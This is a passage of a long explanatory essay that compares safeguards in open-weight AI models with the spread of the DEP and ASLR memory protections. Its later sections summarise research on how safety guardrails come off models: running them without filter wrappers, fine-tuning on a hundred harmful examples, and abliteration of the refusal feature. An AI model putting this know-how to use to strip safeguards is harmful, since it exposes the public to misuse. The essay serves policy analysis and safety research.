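# Removable safeguards in open-weight AI models, compared with operating-system defaults such as DEP and ASLR

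## Background on DEP, ASLR and open-weight models

Data Execution Prevention (DEP) and Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR) are standard protections in modern operating systems. They make it harder for an attacker to take over a computer through a bug in one of its programs. An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually give such models safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop a model from causing harm.

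A computer's owner can switch off DEP and ASLR or patch them out of a program, just as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. DEP and ASLR still became close to universal because operating systems came to apply them by default. Researchers are now trying to build AI safeguards that resist removal, but it is an open question whether these could make protection close to universal in AI models, as operating-system defaults did with DEP and ASLR.

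### What DEP and ASLR prevent

A running program keeps its instructions and its data in the computer's memory. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 100 characters and never checks the length of the input. If an attacker sends 500 characters, the extra 400 overwrite neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow. If the overwritten memory includes an address that the processor will use to find its next instruction, the attacker can control what the program does next. In the classic attack, the oversized input also contains the attacker's own code, and the new address directs the processor to run it.

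Such bugs are old and still common. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI call them "unforgivable defects" in *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), because the software industry has known how to remedy them for twenty years. They can crash programs, leak data or let attackers run their own code, often as a first step towards moving through an organisation's network. The most thorough fix is to write software in programming languages that rule out memory errors, but rewriting existing code takes a great deal of work. DEP and ASLR require less work and make the bugs harder to exploit without removing them.

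DEP stops the processor from running the attacker's input as code. The operating system marks the regions of memory meant for data as non-executable. According to Microsoft's *Data Execution Prevention*, these include the main areas where programs keep their working data. If a program tries to run code from one of these regions, the processor raises an error and the program usually shuts down. Andersen and Abella (2004) concede in *Memory Protection Technologies* that a sudden shutdown is unpleasant for the user, but malicious code running freely could do far more damage. Under DEP, legitimate programs that generate code while they run must explicitly request executable memory, and older programs that never did so could stop working.

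ASLR loads programs and libraries at unpredictable addresses. Older versions of Windows loaded each core library (a file of code that many programs share) at the same preferred address whenever possible. As Google Cloud explains, an attacker who found a useful fragment of code at one address could therefore count on it staying there until an update moved the library. With ASLR, an attack that worked on the attacker's own test machine will probably jump to the wrong address on the victim's. Repeated guessing is seldom practical on Windows, because a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

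DEP and ASLR each cover a gap in the other, as Matt Miller of Microsoft explained in 2010. With DEP alone, an attacker can do without injected code by stringing together fragments of code that the program has already loaded at known addresses. Those fragments can call the system function that makes a region of data executable, which undoes DEP for that region. With ASLR alone, an attacker can fill much of the memory with copies of malicious code, so that a blind jump has a good chance of landing on one. When both are on, the injected copies will not run and the existing fragments are hard to find.

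Miller explained how attackers can still defeat DEP and ASLR together. Most of the combination's strength comes from ASLR, because an attacker who learns the addresses can usually get past DEP with established techniques. The attacker may learn them from a second bug that leaks an address, or from a single library that loads at a fixed address because its maker never turned ASLR on. By 2010 attackers had beaten the combination in web browsers and other applications, although the vast majority of exploits did not attempt it. According to Miller, the two protections are meant to raise the cost of developing an attack and lower the return on it. Since nobody expected them to make attacks impossible, this is a useful standard for AI models too.

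### Weights and what their holder can do

A modern AI model turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the numbers used in those operations, called weights or parameters, until the outputs are good. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. The weights store whatever the model learned in training, including any tendency to refuse certain requests.

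Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, places models on a scale of how much access outsiders have. It starts with models that no outsider can use, followed by models that people can use only through an application, models that they can call from their own software, and models that they can also fine-tune (train further on new data) through the developer's service. Next are models with downloadable weights, and last are models published with their data and code as well.

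Xataka's *Amazon no ha conseguido el mejor modelo de IA del mundo* reports that anyone can use Amazon's Ergo through the company's hosting service, Bedrock, or download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Downloading a model gives the user more control. A host runs the model on its own computers, so it can read and screen customers' requests, limit their number, close accounts or replace the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on a machine they choose, where the developer cannot see how they use it. They can inspect and change the weights, fine-tune the model on any data they like, keep an old version indefinitely and pass copies to others.

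Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Websites can stop offering a model, which deters casual users, but copies already downloaded keep working.

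The distinction between hosted and downloaded models is not absolute. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can use it to override a hosted model's safeguards. Someone who downloads the weights may also lack the hardware to run them. The file for Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended set-up of 64 or more specialised chips. Smaller open-weight models run on a single chip but are less capable.

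Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can act at several stages of a model's life, and the stage determines whether a safeguard survives the download.

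A developer can first add a safeguard by filtering hazardous material, such as technical texts relevant to biological weapons, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The developer can later apply safety tuning, which trains the finished model to refuse harmful requests, though the model may still hold the dangerous knowledge. Finally, the developer can put a wrapper around the model. A wrapper is software separate from the weights, such as a filter that checks each request before it reaches the model or each answer before it reaches the user.

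Companies that host their own models combine these measures and add monitoring, so that one layer may catch what another misses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. This approach suits a company that controls every point of access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists that control among the main advantages of keeping weights closed.

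Developers can publish a filter alongside a model's weights, and many honest users will want one, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" for the holder of a model to disable. The downloaded weights do retain the effects of training, including the refusals from safety tuning and any gaps in knowledge left by filtering the training data. The refusals are easier to remove because safety tuning is itself a round of further training, and another round with different examples can reverse it. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, whereas models trained without the hazardous material resist such retraining far better.

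### The argument by analogy

The case for expecting AI safeguards to follow the path of DEP and ASLR rests on four premises.

1. DEP and ASLR reached nearly everyone only once the platform applied them without waiting for developers or users.
2. Safeguards in open-weight models are also defaults set by the supplier.
3. Most people able to remove those safeguards have no reason to.
4. For those who do have a reason, tamper resistance can take the place of the platform's enforcement.

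In this argument, a default is a setting that applies unless someone changes it. Enforcement means that the platform (the operating system, for DEP and ASLR) blocks software that lacks a protection or prevents anyone from turning the protection off. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal signals so that a safeguard stops working. Tamper resistance is how much work it takes to do this while keeping the model useful. If all four premises hold, a developer could publish a model's weights and still expect its safeguards to stay on nearly everywhere, and removing them would take too much work for most people who wanted to.

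There is good evidence that voluntary adoption of DEP and ASLR left gaps in protection. When DEP arrived in Windows XP in 2004, its default setting covered only Windows' own files and programs that opted in. Programs also had to opt in to ASLR, through a build setting, to preserve compatibility. Microsoft's *software defense mitigating common exploitation techniques* (2013) describes this requirement and a later feature for forcing ASLR on. Meanwhile, attackers had learned to look for files whose makers had not opted in.

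Open-weight safeguards are defaults in the sense that the developer chooses which requests the model will refuse, and a user who changes nothing gets those refusals. They resemble DEP less closely in how they are enforced. The operating system and processor enforce DEP from outside the program, so careless programming alone cannot remove the protection. A downloaded model has no comparable outside enforcement. Its refusals are part of the same file as its abilities, and whoever holds that file controls the machine it runs on.

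It is harder to establish how many people would want to change the default. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users "will not have the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards. Skill may matter little, however. Tse and colleagues observe that ordinary users do not modify weights themselves, but that a capable team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Where such a copy is available, users need little more skill than it takes to download a file, so the premise that many will keep the safeguards depends almost entirely on incentive.

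The fourth premise matters most because it concerns the people whom a default does not stop. It describes an active research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names models that are more "tamper resistant" against harmful fine-tuning as a key aim for the safety of open-weight models. But Casper and colleagues write that a determined user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make the work sufficiently onerous. Miller claimed no more than that for DEP and ASLR, and in this respect the analogy is sound. It is less clear that removing a model's safeguards can be made difficult enough. An attacker facing ASLR must find the right addresses on someone else's machine, while someone who has downloaded a model can work on it in private for as long as they have the money and patience. The *International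 AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of technical measures against misuse of open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

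## How DEP and ASLR went from optional to enforced

The analogy's first premise is that the platform made DEP and ASLR close to universal. A platform can offer a protection that someone has to turn on, turn it on by default, or enforce it so that a program cannot run without it. Windows can treat DEP in any of these ways, depending on a single setting.

### Four policies for DEP

The setting is a system-wide policy with four possible values, which Microsoft's *SetProcessDEPPolicy function (winbase.h)* describes for developers.

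| Policy | Programs that run under DEP | Exceptions | Default for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptIn | Windows' own programs | Administrators can add programs; a program can turn DEP on for itself | Windows on personal computers |
| OptOut | All programs | Administrators can exempt programs; a program can turn DEP off for itself | Windows Server |
| AlwaysOn | All programs | None | – |
| AlwaysOff | No programs | None | – |

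OptIn makes DEP available to software from other companies, OptOut turns it on by default, and AlwaysOn enforces it. For example, an old accounting program whose maker never thought about DEP runs unprotected under OptIn, and nobody notices. Under OptOut it runs with DEP, and the administrator can exempt it if it crashes. AlwaysOn allows no exemptions, so the program won't work on that computer if it is incompatible with DEP.

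AlwaysOn stops careless developers from exempting their programs from DEP, but even this setting leaves the computer's owner in control. An administrator can still change the policy unless Secure Boot (a check on the software that starts the computer) has locked it.

The four policies matter mainly for 32-bit programs, the older of the two types that Windows runs. DEP is always on for 64-bit programs, according to Microsoft's *How to determine that hardware DEP is available and configured*. A 32-bit program can request a change to its own DEP setting while it runs, but the same request from a 64-bit program returns an error.

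Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software, explains in text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2025) why Microsoft could enforce DEP on new software without breaking old programs. In the mid-2000s 64-bit programs were new, so each one had a developer who was still maintaining it and could fix it if a protection broke it. The abandoned programs that Microsoft worried about were 32-bit, so a strict rule for 64-bit software did not affect them. The rule covered more programs as developers moved to 64-bit.

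### Why Microsoft began with opt-in

People buy Windows partly because it runs old software. Lawrence writes that most of these protections were initially off by default because any of them could break a program that had worked on the previous version. DEP stops some older programs, and ASLR can crash those that rely on fixed memory addresses. Such a program may fail at startup, or later and at random. Finding the cause usually requires the source code, which the user does not have.

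Microsoft tried to limit the problems DEP caused for some older programs. Programs built with older versions of ATL, a Microsoft code library, sometimes tried to run small pieces of code from non-executable memory. Under the OptOut setting, Windows catches the resulting error and carries out the instructions itself, so the program keeps running. Windows does not do this under AlwaysOn.

The fear that DEP and ASLR would break programs was reasonable, but making them opt-in left each program's protection up to its developer. Two surveys measured how many developers opted in.

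### What developers did with the choice

The Danish security company Secunia published the first survey on 1 July 2010 (Prince, 2010, *Third-Party Windows Apps Not Using Microsoft Security Features, Researchers Find*). By then DEP had been in Windows for almost six years and ASLR for more than three. Secunia examined 16 popular non-Microsoft programs and found that half used neither protection. Krebs on Security lists the eight: QuickTime, Foxit Reader, Picasa, Java, OpenOffice.org, RealPlayer, VLC and Winamp. Many of them open files from the internet, where a buffer overflow is most useful to an attacker.

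In conclusions reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Secunia Survey of DEP and ASLR* (2010), Secunia described support for DEP and ASLR as "usually trivial to implement" but overlooked by many developers. On Windows Vista, a developer could opt in to DEP by setting a flag when building the program. On Windows XP, the program also had to call a particular function, which Secunia found confused almost all the vendors. Firefox set the flag in June 2008 but did not add the call until July 2009, so its users on XP went without DEP for another year.

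Krebs contacted the makers of all eight unprotected programs. VLC's developers replied that their newest version used both protections, while Foxit and Google promised to add them in later releases. Nobody defended leaving the protections out. Inattention seems to explain most of these omissions better than deliberate objection does, since a little publicity was enough to get a commitment.

Some developers had reasons for leaving the protections off. A month later Krebs on Security (2010) asked antivirus companies the same question, and one answered that Microsoft's protections might suit simpler applications but were insufficient for a security product. A developer who commented on TaoSecurity's post had left them off because they interfered with software licensing schemes. Thomas Kristensen of Secunia gave a more ordinary reason in Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's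 DEP*, saying that DEP can make a buggy program crash and that a developer who sees this may choose stability over security.

Microsoft published its own survey of 41 popular consumer applications in March 2011. Schwartz (2011), in *Microsoft Blames Poor Development Practices For Security Risks*, reports that 71% fully enabled DEP but only 34% fully enabled ASLR. Another 46% enabled ASLR on some of their files, and 20% on none, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP*. Only a fifth of security products fully enabled ASLR. According to Schwartz, the sample included some of Microsoft's own programs, which generally used both protections, so the figures for outside developers alone may have been lower.

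In its report, Microsoft called the uptake of ASLR "very slow" after more than four years, but Gary McGraw of the security firm Cigital was pleasantly surprised that it was so high, given that ASLR can be technically awkward to add. Jeff Jones of Microsoft attributed DEP's lead to its earlier arrival and simplicity. For the first premise, the important figure is the 46% of applications with partial ASLR, because partial ASLR can provide very little protection.

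### One unprotected file can be enough

A typical program loads dozens of files, many of them libraries written by someone else, and each file has to opt in to ASLR separately. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* (2010), by Matt Miller, notes that many of the exploits that had beaten DEP and ASLR together relied on libraries at predictable addresses, often from third-party components.

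Secunia found that ten libraries in Firefox 3.6.3 had not opted in to ASLR and were all set to load at the same fixed address. Only one library can occupy an address at a time, and the same one always loaded there, so an attacker knew where to find its code on every victim's computer, even though Windows had scattered the rest of the browser. Knowing that one address was usually enough to get past DEP as well. Mozilla was already adding ASLR to the ten libraries when Secunia published its survey.

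It could not do the same for other companies' plug-ins. All the browsers in Microsoft's survey fully supported ASLR, but only 30% of the browser plug-ins did. A user who installed a plug-in without full support added a file with a predictable address to an otherwise well-protected browser.

Cevik's 2012 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Memory Corruption Mitigations and Their Implementation Progress in Third-Party Windows Applications*, examined 45 popular 32-bit programs on Windows 7. ASLR was on in 76% of the programs' files, but only four programs had it on in every file. DEP, which applies to a whole running program, was on in 65% of the files that a user can launch directly. Three quarters of the programs contained files from more than one company, and their makers could not always add ASLR to other companies' files because rebuilding a library requires its source code.

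Microsoft responded with a tool called EMET, which let administrators impose protections on programs whose developers had not opted in. In 2010 Microsoft added mandatory ASLR to EMET, which moved every library to an unpredictable address whether or not its developer had allowed for that. Miller reported that mandatory ASLR had stopped real attacks. But administrators had to opt in to this enforcement and then test each program, since a forced protection might crash it. Microsoft later replaced EMET with a similar feature built into Windows, where enforcement remained opt-in. Lawrence advises most people to leave that feature alone, reasoning that Microsoft would already have turned on any protection that was safe for every program.

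### Changing the default in the build tools

Microsoft also made ASLR the default in Visual Studio, which most Windows developers use to build their programs. Its linker (the tool that joins compiled code into a finished file) began opting programs in to ASLR unless the developer turned this off. Cevik dates the change to the 2008 version in one place and the 2010 version in another. After the change, even a developer who had never heard of ASLR would get it by rebuilding the program with a current version of the tools.

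Cevik's figures suggest that such defaults are powerful. Two other protections in the thesis both guard the records that tell a Windows program how to handle errors. Visual Studio has applied the first, SafeSEH, by default since 2003, and Cevik found it in 91% of the relevant files. Developers had to change a Windows registry setting to get the second, SEHOP, and the developers of only two of the 45 programs had done so.

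That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the default, because SEHOP was also five years newer, so developers had had less time to adopt it. One protection, pointer encoding, was an exception. Cevik found that 77% of files used it, even though it required extra function calls. Still, age alone does not easily explain the broad pattern, since developers had had four years to change one setting.

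A default in the build tools has no effect on files that nobody rebuilds. An operating system can deal with those files only by overriding their settings, as mandatory ASLR did, or by refusing to load them.

### Android refuses to run unprotected programs

Google chose refusal for Android only after several years of preparation. Android gained hardware-backed protection against running data as code in version 2.3 and ASLR in version 4.0, according to its list of security features. Full ASLR also requires programs to be position-independent executables (PIEs), which can run correctly from any address. Android 4.1 added support for PIEs.

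Google then built all of Android's own dynamically linked programs (those that load shared libraries when they start) as PIEs, starting with version 4.1, for the two main types of processor. A very large number of people used these programs, and in early 2014, after almost two years, Nick Kralevich of the Android security team had heard no complaints about real-world speed, despite the earlier fear that ASLR would slow phones down.

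*Remove support for non-PIE executables* (Kralevich, 2014) then changed Android's program loader in May 2014 to accept only position-independent programs. The change reached the public in Android 5.0. In *Vendor adoption of PIE*, Kralevich (2015) told other Linux developers that programs built the old way would now produce an error, and expressed hope that other Linux distributions would do the same. Android's release notes limit the rule to dynamically linked programs, so statically linked programs were exempt.

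Android's requirement that code be position-independent disrupted less than it might have. Kralevich pointed out that developers of ordinary Android apps had compiled their code that way since the first release. The rule mostly affected standalone programs, a small part of what people ran on their phones. Microsoft, by contrast, had faced decades of software from companies that no longer existed.

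Google has since made this approach routine. Each Android app declares the Android version it targets with a number called the API level. According to Android's developer guide, when Google tightens a rule, apps that target older versions keep the old behaviour, sometimes with a warning. For apps that target the new version, the system refuses to load any file that breaks the rule. Developers tended not to check the system log for warnings until their apps stopped working, so preview versions of Android also show the warnings on screen.

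Google used this method to tighten both protections on Android. Some 32-bit libraries contained code that the system had to rewrite with the right addresses as it loaded them, so the code had to be in writable memory. Android warned about these libraries from API level 19 and refused to load them from level 23. The 64-bit version had never allowed them, as with DEP on Windows. From level 26, Android also rejected any library with memory that was both writable and executable, which DEP exists to prevent. By then, Google knew of only one commercial product that still caused this problem, and its maker already had a fix.

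A warning period is of little use unless enforcement follows. One commenter on TaoSecurity's post recalled advising an organisation that was adopting a stack protection from HP. The plan was to log violations for about nine months and then block them, but the organisation turned on the logging and forgot to start blocking. Although this is only an anecdote, it illustrates what Google gained by tying each refusal to a numbered release.

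### Devices whose makers build their own system

Routers, cameras and network storage devices also run operating systems, usually versions of Linux. Their manufacturers choose the Linux version, compile the programs and package everything as firmware, the software built into a device. No company like Microsoft or Google has the authority to change their defaults or reject their files.

The Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL), a small non-profit that tests software security, examined how manufacturers used this freedom. Its data set, described in Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* (2019), covers 4,956 firmware versions for 1,294 products from 22 manufacturers, released from 2003 to early 2019. CITL checked more than 3.3 million compiled files for protections such as ASLR, stack guards, which detect some overflows before they can redirect a program, and non-executable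 stacks (the stack is one of the main areas where a program keeps its working data). On average, an update was more likely to remove a protection than to add one, and no manufacturer showed a positive trend over the 15 years.

Decipher describes a 2017 update for a Ubiquiti wireless access point that removed ASLR altogether and cut the share of files with stack guards from about 70% to almost zero. CITL's lead engineer, Parker Thompson, could only guess at the cause. Most likely, a team adds a useful library, finds that it will not build with some hardening flag turned on, and removes the flag. The team's routine tests would not catch the loss. Thompson said a Windows build examined in the same way would show nearly complete coverage.

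Counting hardening flags is a crude way to judge security. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that a manufacturer could write flawless code in a safer language and score zero, or enable every flag while leaving default passwords in place. This is a fair objection to ranking products by their flags, but it matters less when the question is whether manufacturers adopt protections without being required to.

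*Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger study that compared firmware with desktop software. The researchers collected 18,020 firmware images and could unpack 10,685 of them, which contained nearly three million compiled files. They studied only Linux-based devices, which generally have the hardware that the protections need, so missing hardware support could not explain most of the gap in protection between firmware and desktop software. For comparison, they analysed about 34,000 files from Debian, a widely used version of Linux for desktop computers.

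| Protection | All firmware files | Average across manufacturers | Debian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable stack (a form of DEP) | 76.2% | 41.5% | 99.7% |
| Built for ASLR | 11.6% | 16.5% | 94.0% |
| Stack guards | 29.7% | 10.7% | 85.3% |

The first two columns differ because one manufacturer, Synology, supplied nearly half of the files. By either measure, ASLR was rare in firmware and nearly universal on the desktop.

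Devices exposed to the internet were no better protected than the others. Protections also didn't generally improve as manufacturers updated their products. Yu and colleagues found more than one firmware version for 699 products. Between the earliest and latest versions, the share of files with stack guards rose in 83 products, fell in 121, and stayed the same in the rest.

Overhead may partly explain why some firmware lacked these protections. On a small test computer, the five protections in the study together slowed programs by about 11% and made their files about 17% larger. But the non-executable stack added no measurable overhead, and it was still missing from about a quarter of firmware programs. Most of those programs ran on MIPS, a type of processor common in routers, and lacked the protection because Linux itself used to place executable code on the stack there. Other gaps seem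 to reflect manufacturers' choices. AVM, for instance, built 91% of its programs for ASLR, while several competitors built less than 10% of theirs for it.

The researchers did not ask manufacturers for their reasons, but they traced two likely causes through the firmware. The first is outdated tools. Many manufacturers assemble their systems with Buildroot, a free program that automates the work. Buildroot did not fully support stack guards until 2013, eight years after the standard compiler did, and manufacturers then used versions that were on average five years out of date. The second is copying. Only about 9% of the files were unique, and more than 11,000 distinct files appeared in the products of two or more manufacturers. Copying spreads an unprotected file from product to product, and its new users may be unable to rebuild it.

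According to Boing Boing's *Assessing the security of devices by measuring how many difficult things* (2019), CITL's researchers suggested that, because of the same duplication, a fix at a single point, such as Buildroot, might improve many products at once. This would apply the Visual Studio remedy to devices, but it would depend on manufacturers using a recent version of the build tool.

### Defaults did most of the work

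Debian's figures complicate the first premise. ASLR covered 94% of its programs, even though Linux systems did not normally refuse to run unprotected programs, as Kralevich's appeal to other distributions implies. Yu and colleagues found that Debian's standard compiler set-up turned on every protection they measured. A good default, in tools that developers keep up to date, can therefore bring coverage close to universal without the system refusing to run unprotected programs.

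Refusing to run software that still doesn't comply is easiest to introduce once a default has made most software compliant. Even a small amount of noncompliant software matters, because one file loaded at a predictable address can expose a whole program. Google built its own programs to the new standard before it rejected other developers' noncompliant ones. Microsoft enforced DEP where there was little old software to break, and settled for defaults and optional tools elsewhere.

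In device firmware, the share of programs with a non-executable stack rose from almost nothing before 2010 to nearly 100% in the most recent releases. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to newer versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including a 2016 change that fixed the problem on MIPS processors. Manufacturers got this protection by updating the kernel, whereas ASLR depended on how they built each program, and its adoption did not improve.

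On personal computers and phones, the platform did move DEP and ASLR from optional to enforced, provided that "the platform" includes the build tools as well as the operating system. The companies that supplied these to developers could turn the protections on by default, and could later refuse programs that still lacked them. Where a device manufacturer chose the tools, built the programs and controlled the operating system, protection depended on how much that manufacturer cared about it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in a similar position to the device manufacturer, since they choose both the copy of the model and the software that runs it.

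## Three ways safeguards come off an open-weight model

The analogy's second premise is that an open-weight model's safeguards are defaults set by its supplier, as DEP and ASLR came to be. Someone can end up with an unprotected model by running it without its wrapper, fine-tuning it, or abliterating it (editing its weights so that it stops refusing). The nearest software equivalents are, respectively, leaving an optional protection off, rebuilding a program without its hardening flags, and patching a check out of a compiled program.

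### Leaving off the wrapper

The second premise is wrong for wrappers. Downloaded weights do not come with a filter running, so a developer who wants one has to choose it, install it and connect it to the model.

Meta's Llama Guard, an early example from 2023, is a separate language model that reads requests and answers, classifies them as safe or unsafe and labels the type of risk. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used a later version to grade answers. That version has 8 billion weights, as many as some of the models tested. Meta promoted a "safety layer" for its Llama models, but Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* points out that users had to download it separately and install it by hand. Meta's researchers knew that Llama 3 sometimes complied with clearly malicious prompts,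 and wrote that they expected developers to add guardrails "as a best practice". Many developers left DEP and ASLR off when those protections depended on them in the same way.

OpenAI took a similar approach in October 2025, when *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight classifiers, models that sort text into categories, as separate downloads from the company's general-purpose open-weight models. A developer writes a policy, such as a gaming forum's rules on discussing cheats, and the classifier applies it to each message and gives a verdict with its reasoning. Developers decide "how, if at all," to use the verdicts. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, designed to work with the classifier. Both the classifier and the policies are optional for a developer building an app for teenagers.

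This is close to DEP under the OptIn policy, but adding a wrapper takes more work than changing a build setting. A classifier needs a policy, its own memory and computing time for every message it checks. OpenAI warns that its classifiers can be too slow and compute-intensive to run on everything. In some of its recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total computing power. Device manufacturers often left out non-executable stacks even though these had no measurable overhead, so it would be surprising if every developer ran a classifier.

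Many businesses will still want a safety classifier for their own reasons. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, gives the example of a company that doesn't want its customer service chatbot to be rude or to reveal its internal rules on refunds. Nolan also reports that David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, warned that attackers could study the published classifiers to find ways past them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that determined attackers would succeed anyway, and that the tools were still useful against "the less-determined folks". Defaults are also most useful against less-determined attackers, but a classifier stops them only if the developer has installed it.

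### Fine-tuning by accident and on purpose

Refusals from safety tuning fit the second premise better, because they come with the weights. But many people download a model to change it, for example by fine-tuning a general model for medicine, law or programming.

A developer who rebuilds a program can drop its hardening flags by accident or deliberately. A Ubiquiti firmware update probably lost ASLR by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured both kinds of loss in AI models. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

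| Training examples | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Ordinary instructions, first set | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Ordinary instructions, second set | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Questions about images | 0% → 18.8% | Not tested |

Training on 100 harmful examples largely undid safety tuning for which developers had used thousands or even millions of examples. Training on ordinary examples did much less damage, but that damage was accidental. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might lose some of their safety tuning, or that training them to be helpful might conflict with refusing harmful requests.

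Accidental loss can be far worse than this. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that training on 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests a model fulfilled from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. The damage was comparable whether they chose examples that conflicted strongly with the safety tuning, examples that conflicted little, or examples at random. This counts against earlier researchers' explanation that a few unusual examples happened to push the weights in a harmful direction.

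Their explanation is that safety tuning mostly controls what a model does with harmful knowledge it already has. A model processes each request through a series of layers, and the researchers compared how strongly it favoured words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer at each layer. In the safety-tuned model, the refusal signal overtook the compliance signal near the final layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher.

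Guo and colleagues also measured how much the most disruptive small change to the weights would affect an answer (the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix). In part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals after fine-tuning, but only about 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. That fits the behaviour they saw, in which refusals collapsed while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples could restore the refusals. Making the model begin its answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut harmful compliance by 50%, without any change to the weights. The fine-tuned model therefore still contains much of what it needs to refuse, and in this respect the comparison with a rebuilt program is too pessimistic.

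Other researchers have found smaller losses, or none. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on several harmless tasks and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. By the end of training, the two largest were about as safe as when they started, one had become safer, and only the smallest had become less safe on average. Some of the apparent loss of safety during training was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer every question, including the unsafe ones, with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

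Studies also disagree about the effect of longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually fell early and then recovered. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a steady decline, which was severe with harmful data and milder with mathematics and code. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up altered the safety results surprisingly often, which may explain part of the disagreement.

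Published models give a better idea of the typical loss. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public fine-tuned models with the safety-tuned originals. Eight models related to a small Llama model scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety, while four related to a Qwen model showed no average drop. One of the eight was the Llama model before its safety tuning, and without it the average drop is about 3.1 points. The sample was small and deliberately included models that people had intentionally made unsafe.

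Results also varied among medical models. According to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the general models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. A careful developer can apparently avoid this loss of safety, but has to test for it. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that their fine-tuned model has become less safe.

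Testing whether a model refuses requests is much harder than checking a program's hardening flags. The Cyber Independent Testing Lab could check millions of firmware files because a flag is either present or absent. A model's file has no comparable flag for refusal, so a tester has to ask the model many questions. The result depends on the questions and on who or what judges the answers.

In software, the remedy for accidental loss of safeguards was to change the default in the build tools. Qi and colleagues proposed an equivalent for AI: fine-tuning software that mixes safety examples into the training data unless the developer opts out. When they added 250 to 1,000 such examples to the first set of ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of most-harmful answers was 19.7% to 22.1%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before fine-tuning. The default would therefore have prevented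 less than half of the increase.

Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing the damage, and note that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to apply them. Han and Takahashi's repair, an add-on that developers can attach without retraining, raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. These measures don't restrain someone who removes the safeguards deliberately, because that person can skip the safety examples and the repair.

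### Abliteration and its side effects

A model's refusals depend heavily on a simple feature of its internal signals. Abliteration suppresses that feature by editing the weights, without further training. Han and Takahashi's add-on instead strengthens the feature.

The software counterpart is a cracked program. Someone without the source code finds the part of the finished file that, for instance, checks for a valid licence, and changes it so that the program runs without one. Both edits need only the finished file, and whoever makes one can share the result with people who could not have made it themselves.

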